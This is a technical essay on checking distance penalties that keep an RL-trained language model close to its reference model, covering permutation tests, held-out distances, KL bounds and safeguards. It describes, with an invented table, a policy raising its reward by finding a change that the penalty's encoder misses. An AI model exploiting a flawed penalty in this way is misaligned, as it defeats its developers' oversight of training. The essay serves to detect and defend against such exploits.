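A permutation test checks whether chance could explain a measured distance. The developer pools the responses from both models, reassigns the model labels at random, recomputes the distance, and repeats this a few hundred times. If the two models are identical, the true labelling is no different from the random ones, so its distance has at most a 5% chance of ranking in the top 5%. This holds for any estimator and any sample size. Tran and Schreuder (2025) confirmed it for the sliced distance in *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample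 Test with Sliced Wasserstein*. With 50 samples from each of two identical 60-dimensional distributions, their test falsely detected a difference in 4.8% to 5.0% of 2,000 runs.

A permutation test for a per-prompt distance should shuffle model labels only among responses to the same prompt. Shuffling across prompts would give the two groups different mixtures of prompts, which could raise the shuffled distances and hide a real difference. With only one response per prompt from each model, the test can never detect a difference, because swapping the two labels leaves the distance between the responses unchanged and every shuffled plug-in estimate equals the original.

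The test should raise an alarm about 5% of the time when it compares two halves of the reference sample. More frequent alarms suggest a bug, such as a different length limit for the two halves. Comparing the reference with an altered copy shows how small a change the estimator can detect. Tran and Schreuder prove that, for the sliced test, this threshold depends on the smaller of the sample size and the number of directions, so the two should grow together. Their test was weaker than standard kernel tests at detecting a shift in the mean, although adding directions helped. Their experiments used synthetic data and handwritten digits.

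Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, ran similar tests on language models. They measured the similarity of two responses by counting the positions where they have the same token. With 25 prompts and an average of ten responses per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% for detecting compressed or watermarked versions of a model. It also detected fine-tuning of Llama-3 8B more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

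A sensitive test will therefore flag almost any policy soon after training starts. After that, a significant result adds little information, and the size of the distance matters more. A test that finds no difference may also have missed one. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025), which compares a model's responses before and after a prompt change, notes that its test is sensitive only to differences in the chosen similarity scores.

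### Known changes

The developer next checks whether the estimate responds to the right differences by changing one half of the reference responses and measuring the distance between the two halves.

| Change | Sensible result | Likely cause of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase each answer | Close to the noise floor | The encoder reacts to wording |
| Negate each conclusion | Far above the floor | The encoder places opposite answers close together |
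| Shuffle a growing share of the words | A steady rise | The encoder ignores word order |
| Repeat one answer for each prompt | Clearly above the floor | The estimator favours a loss of variety |

For W1, changing only some of the responses gives a more exact check. If a fraction s of the responses changes, the gap in the dual form is s times as large for every scoring function, so the true W1 is exactly s times its value for a full change. Negating a fifth of the answers should give a fifth of the distance that negating all of them gives. If the estimate hardly moves until half of the answers have changed, it will miss the early stages of a real shift.

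Kornhardt and colleagues ran checks of this kind on SOL. With GPT-2 Large as the encoder, swapping adjacent words multiplied the distance by 9.6, but reordering whole sentences multiplied it by only 2.6. Their ten disruptions included no paraphrases or negations, so a developer who wants a penalty that tracks meaning has to add those tests.

Sampling temperature provides another check, since samples from the reference at temperature 1 should be closer to it than samples at 0.7 or 1.3. Kornhardt and colleagues compared real web text with GPT-2 Large's output at five temperatures, and all four of their encoders gave the lowest distance at 0.9 or 1.0. However, a small change in how the encoder reads a text can make the ranking wrong. When they fed each text to the encoder OLMo-2-1B twice in a row and kept only the states from the second copy, so that every state could depend on the whole text,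 the distance was lowest at 1.3, the highest temperature they tried. Putting a separator between the two copies moved the minimum back to 0.9.

### Which settings can settle

More iterations and more slices reduce numerical error, so the estimate should stop changing as they increase, as SOL's did at about 1,024 directions. But changing ε changes the quantity being estimated. A developer can look for a range of ε in which the ranking of the known changes stays the same, but shouldn't expect a single value for the distance.

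As the sample grows, the noise floor can fall so slowly that the estimate looks settled even though nearly all of it is still error. Tracking the difference between the estimate for a known change and the noise floor is safer. If that difference is still growing, the sample is too small.

### A second distance during training

During training, the developer should track the penalty alongside a held-out distance, which the policy is not trained against and which uses a different encoder and method. The developer should compute both on the same prompts, with the same number of responses, at every checkpoint. Dividing each by its own noise floor puts them on comparable scales.

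The numbers in the next table are invented. The penalty is a sliced distance with encoder A, and the held-out distance is a Sinkhorn divergence with encoder B. The last two columns swap the encoders. The table gives each distance as a multiple of its noise floor.

| Step | Reward | Penalty (A, sliced) | Held-out (B, Sinkhorn) | A, Sinkhorn | B, sliced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.40 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
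| 1,000 | 0.62 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,500 | 0.81 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| 2,000 | 1.04 | 2.5 | 6.9 | 2.6 | 6.2 |

The penalty and the held-out distance rise together until step 1,000. After that, the penalty stays almost flat while the held-out distance triples and the reward keeps rising, which is consistent with the policy having found a change that the penalty does not detect. The last two columns help locate the fault. Both distances that use encoder A are flat and both that use encoder B rise, so the problem is probably encoder A, and more slices would not fix it. If both Sinkhorn distances had risen instead, the sliced method would be the likely cause.

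Encoder B may be detecting a trivial change, such as a new way of formatting lists. To find out whether the change is harmful, the developer has to read responses from steps 1,000 and 2,000 side by side, starting with the prompts on which the held-out distance grew most. If the later responses are worse, training can restart from step 1,000 with a better penalty.

The token-matching measure used by Gao and colleagues is a useful addition because it needs no encoder. For each prompt, it sums the squared differences between the two models' probabilities of each token at each position. Suppose the reference outputs "5" mg with probability 0.9 and "50" mg with probability 0.1, and the policy reverses these probabilities. If each number is one token, that position contributes 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28, even if the two answers have nearly the same embedding. But the measure counts harmless rewording as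 a change, and one extra word at the start of a response shifts every later token. It also misses changes in which tokens occur together if the probabilities at each position stay the same.

A held-out distance stops being useful as a check if the developer keeps using it to choose β or select checkpoints, because those choices then favour policies whose distance it underestimates. A third measure, used only once at the end, avoids this.

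### An upper limit from KL

The KL divergence gives a limit on W1 that doesn't depend on the estimator. Total variation is the lowest probability, over all transport plans, that the two responses in a pair differ. Under the plan that achieves this minimum, a pair costs nothing if its responses match and at most D if they differ, where D is the largest ground cost. The expected cost is then at most D times the total variation, and W1 can't be higher than that. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) states this bound. Pinsker's inequality limits total variation to √(KL/2), so

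W1 ≤ D × total variation ≤ D × √(KL/2).

Embeddings of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so D is 2. If the KL divergence is 0.02 nats, W1 is at most 2 × √(0.02/2) = 0.2, and an estimate of 0.9 would contain an error of at least 0.7. The bound also covers changes that the encoder misses, because W1 under the intended distance is at most 0.2 too if that distance never puts two texts more than 2 apart. It also holds for averages over prompts, so the developer can use the average KL. *GANs with Conditional Independence Graphs* (2020) proves the general version, which gives a weaker bound for W2 of D times the square root of the total variation, or 0.63 in this example.

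The limit stops being useful at a KL of 2 nats, where it reaches D, the largest possible value of W1. An average of only 0.01 nats per token adds up to 2 nats over 200 tokens. A policy that draws 20 responses from the reference and keeps the one with the highest reward has a KL of about 2.05 nats, assuming no ties.

A developer can tighten the limit on W1 by estimating total variation directly from the two models' probabilities. In the best-of-20 example, total variation is 0.81, so W1 is at most 1.62. That is below 2 but still too high to rule out a serious change.

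A small W1 does not guarantee a small KL divergence. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) uses the density 1 + sin(2πnx) on the interval from 0 to 1, which oscillates n times around the uniform density. Mass only has to move from each peak to the trough beside it, so W1 from the uniform distribution is 1/(2πn), or 0.0016 at n = 100. But the total variation is 0.32 and the KL divergence is 0.31 nats for every n.

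With finitely many texts, W1 is at least the total variation multiplied by the smallest distance between two different texts. If that distance is 0.001, two models can have a W1 of 0.001 and a total variation of 1, which means they have no responses in common.

### Protections and their costs

**Fresh slices.** Drawing new directions at every update takes almost no extra computation, but it makes the penalty noisier and protects only against shifts that a fixed set would miss because they are perpendicular to all its directions. Fixed directions are better for comparing checkpoints because the same random error then affects every checkpoint. Kornhardt and colleagues fix the directions within each comparison, but they evaluate finished language models, so their experiments do not test fresh slices as a protection during training.

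**Retraining the critic.** Retraining addresses errors from an outdated critic and requires several critic updates for each policy update. Experiments by Ye and colleagues support retraining for language models, though not for a transport distance.

To keep the policy from returning to an earlier exploit, the developer can save old critics and penalize the policy by the largest gap any of them measures on fresh responses. If every critic satisfies the Lipschitz limit, the largest expected gap is at most W1, though sampling noise pushes the measured maximum up slightly. Each saved critic also has to score every response.

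Basing the penalty on the largest distance found by several encoders helps guard against errors in the ground cost, because a change then goes unpenalized only if every encoder fails to detect it. The distances must first be put on a common scale, or the encoder with the largest numbers will always determine the penalty. Each encoder also has to process every response, and the penalty becomes stricter, since it can rise when just one encoder assigns too large a distance to a harmless paraphrase.

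Taking the largest cost across encoders for each pair of texts, before finding the transport plan, is stricter still. The resulting distance is at least as large as the largest distance from any single encoder, and it can detect a change that each encoder registers in only some of the responses. The *AdvFD* experiments on image generators support using more than one encoder. For text, the evidence from Franca and Tong comes from finished models.

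A developer could also penalize the policy by the upper end of a confidence interval for the distance, instead of by the estimate itself. This guards against underestimates caused by a limited sample, including a stored reference sample that the policy is repeatedly compared with. It does not correct for a poor encoder or a weak critic, either of which may put the whole interval far below the intended distance.

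Valid confidence intervals for the distance are also hard to obtain. Because the plug-in estimate is biased, an interval centred on it can miss the true distance. For distributions on a line, del Barrio and colleagues show that the bias becomes negligible under extra conditions, and the usual normal interval is then valid. But their general result for this case requires one distribution to have no gaps, and responses that form separate clusters don't meet that condition. For W1, the limiting distribution is also not normal when the two models are identical, so the usual interval is least reliable when the model is close to the reference.

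Using the upper limit as a training penalty can also favour repetition. An added margin that is the same for every policy has no effect on training, but one that depends on the spread of the scores is smaller for a policy that repeats itself. For example, if a critic's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 under each model, with 16 responses from each, the 95% margin is 1.645 × √(0.25/16 + 0.25/16) = 0.29. If the policy always gives the same answer, its scores have no spread and the margin falls to 0.21.

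The upper limit is more useful for reporting the distance of a chosen checkpoint. With 50 checkpoints and a standard deviation of 0.045, adding a margin of 0.14 to each estimate gives upper limits that all hold at once with at least 95% confidence, if the errors are normal. Measuring the chosen checkpoint again on fresh responses avoids the selection error and needs a smaller margin. Del Barrio and colleagues give a mathematical analysis and do not test such a penalty on language models.

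Keeping a small KL penalty alongside the transport penalty gives some protection against every kind of change the transport estimate misses, because KL rises with any change in the response probabilities. It adds little computation when the reference policy's token probabilities are already available. The main drawback is that it reintroduces a penalty on harmless rewording, which the transport distance was supposed to allow.

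A small KL weight may not stop training from favoring an undetected change. In the earlier example, the training objective was 0.5 for the undetected change and 0.1 for a modest, correctly measured one. Suppose their KL divergences are 2 and 0.5 nats. The KL weight then has to exceed 0.4/1.5, or about 0.27, before the modest change scores higher. With a weight of 0.05, the undetected change still scores 0.4, compared with 0.075 for the modest one. A small weight also leaves the limit on W1 too loose to be useful. If a policy can gain 0.6 in reward, a weight of 0.05 guarantees only that the best policy's KL is at most 12 nats. Guaranteeing at most 0.02 nats would take a weight of 30.

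Chittepu and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues, and Seneque and colleagues each combined a KL term with a transport or discriminator term in experiments on language models. None of them separately tested whether the KL term stops a policy from exploiting errors in the estimated distance.
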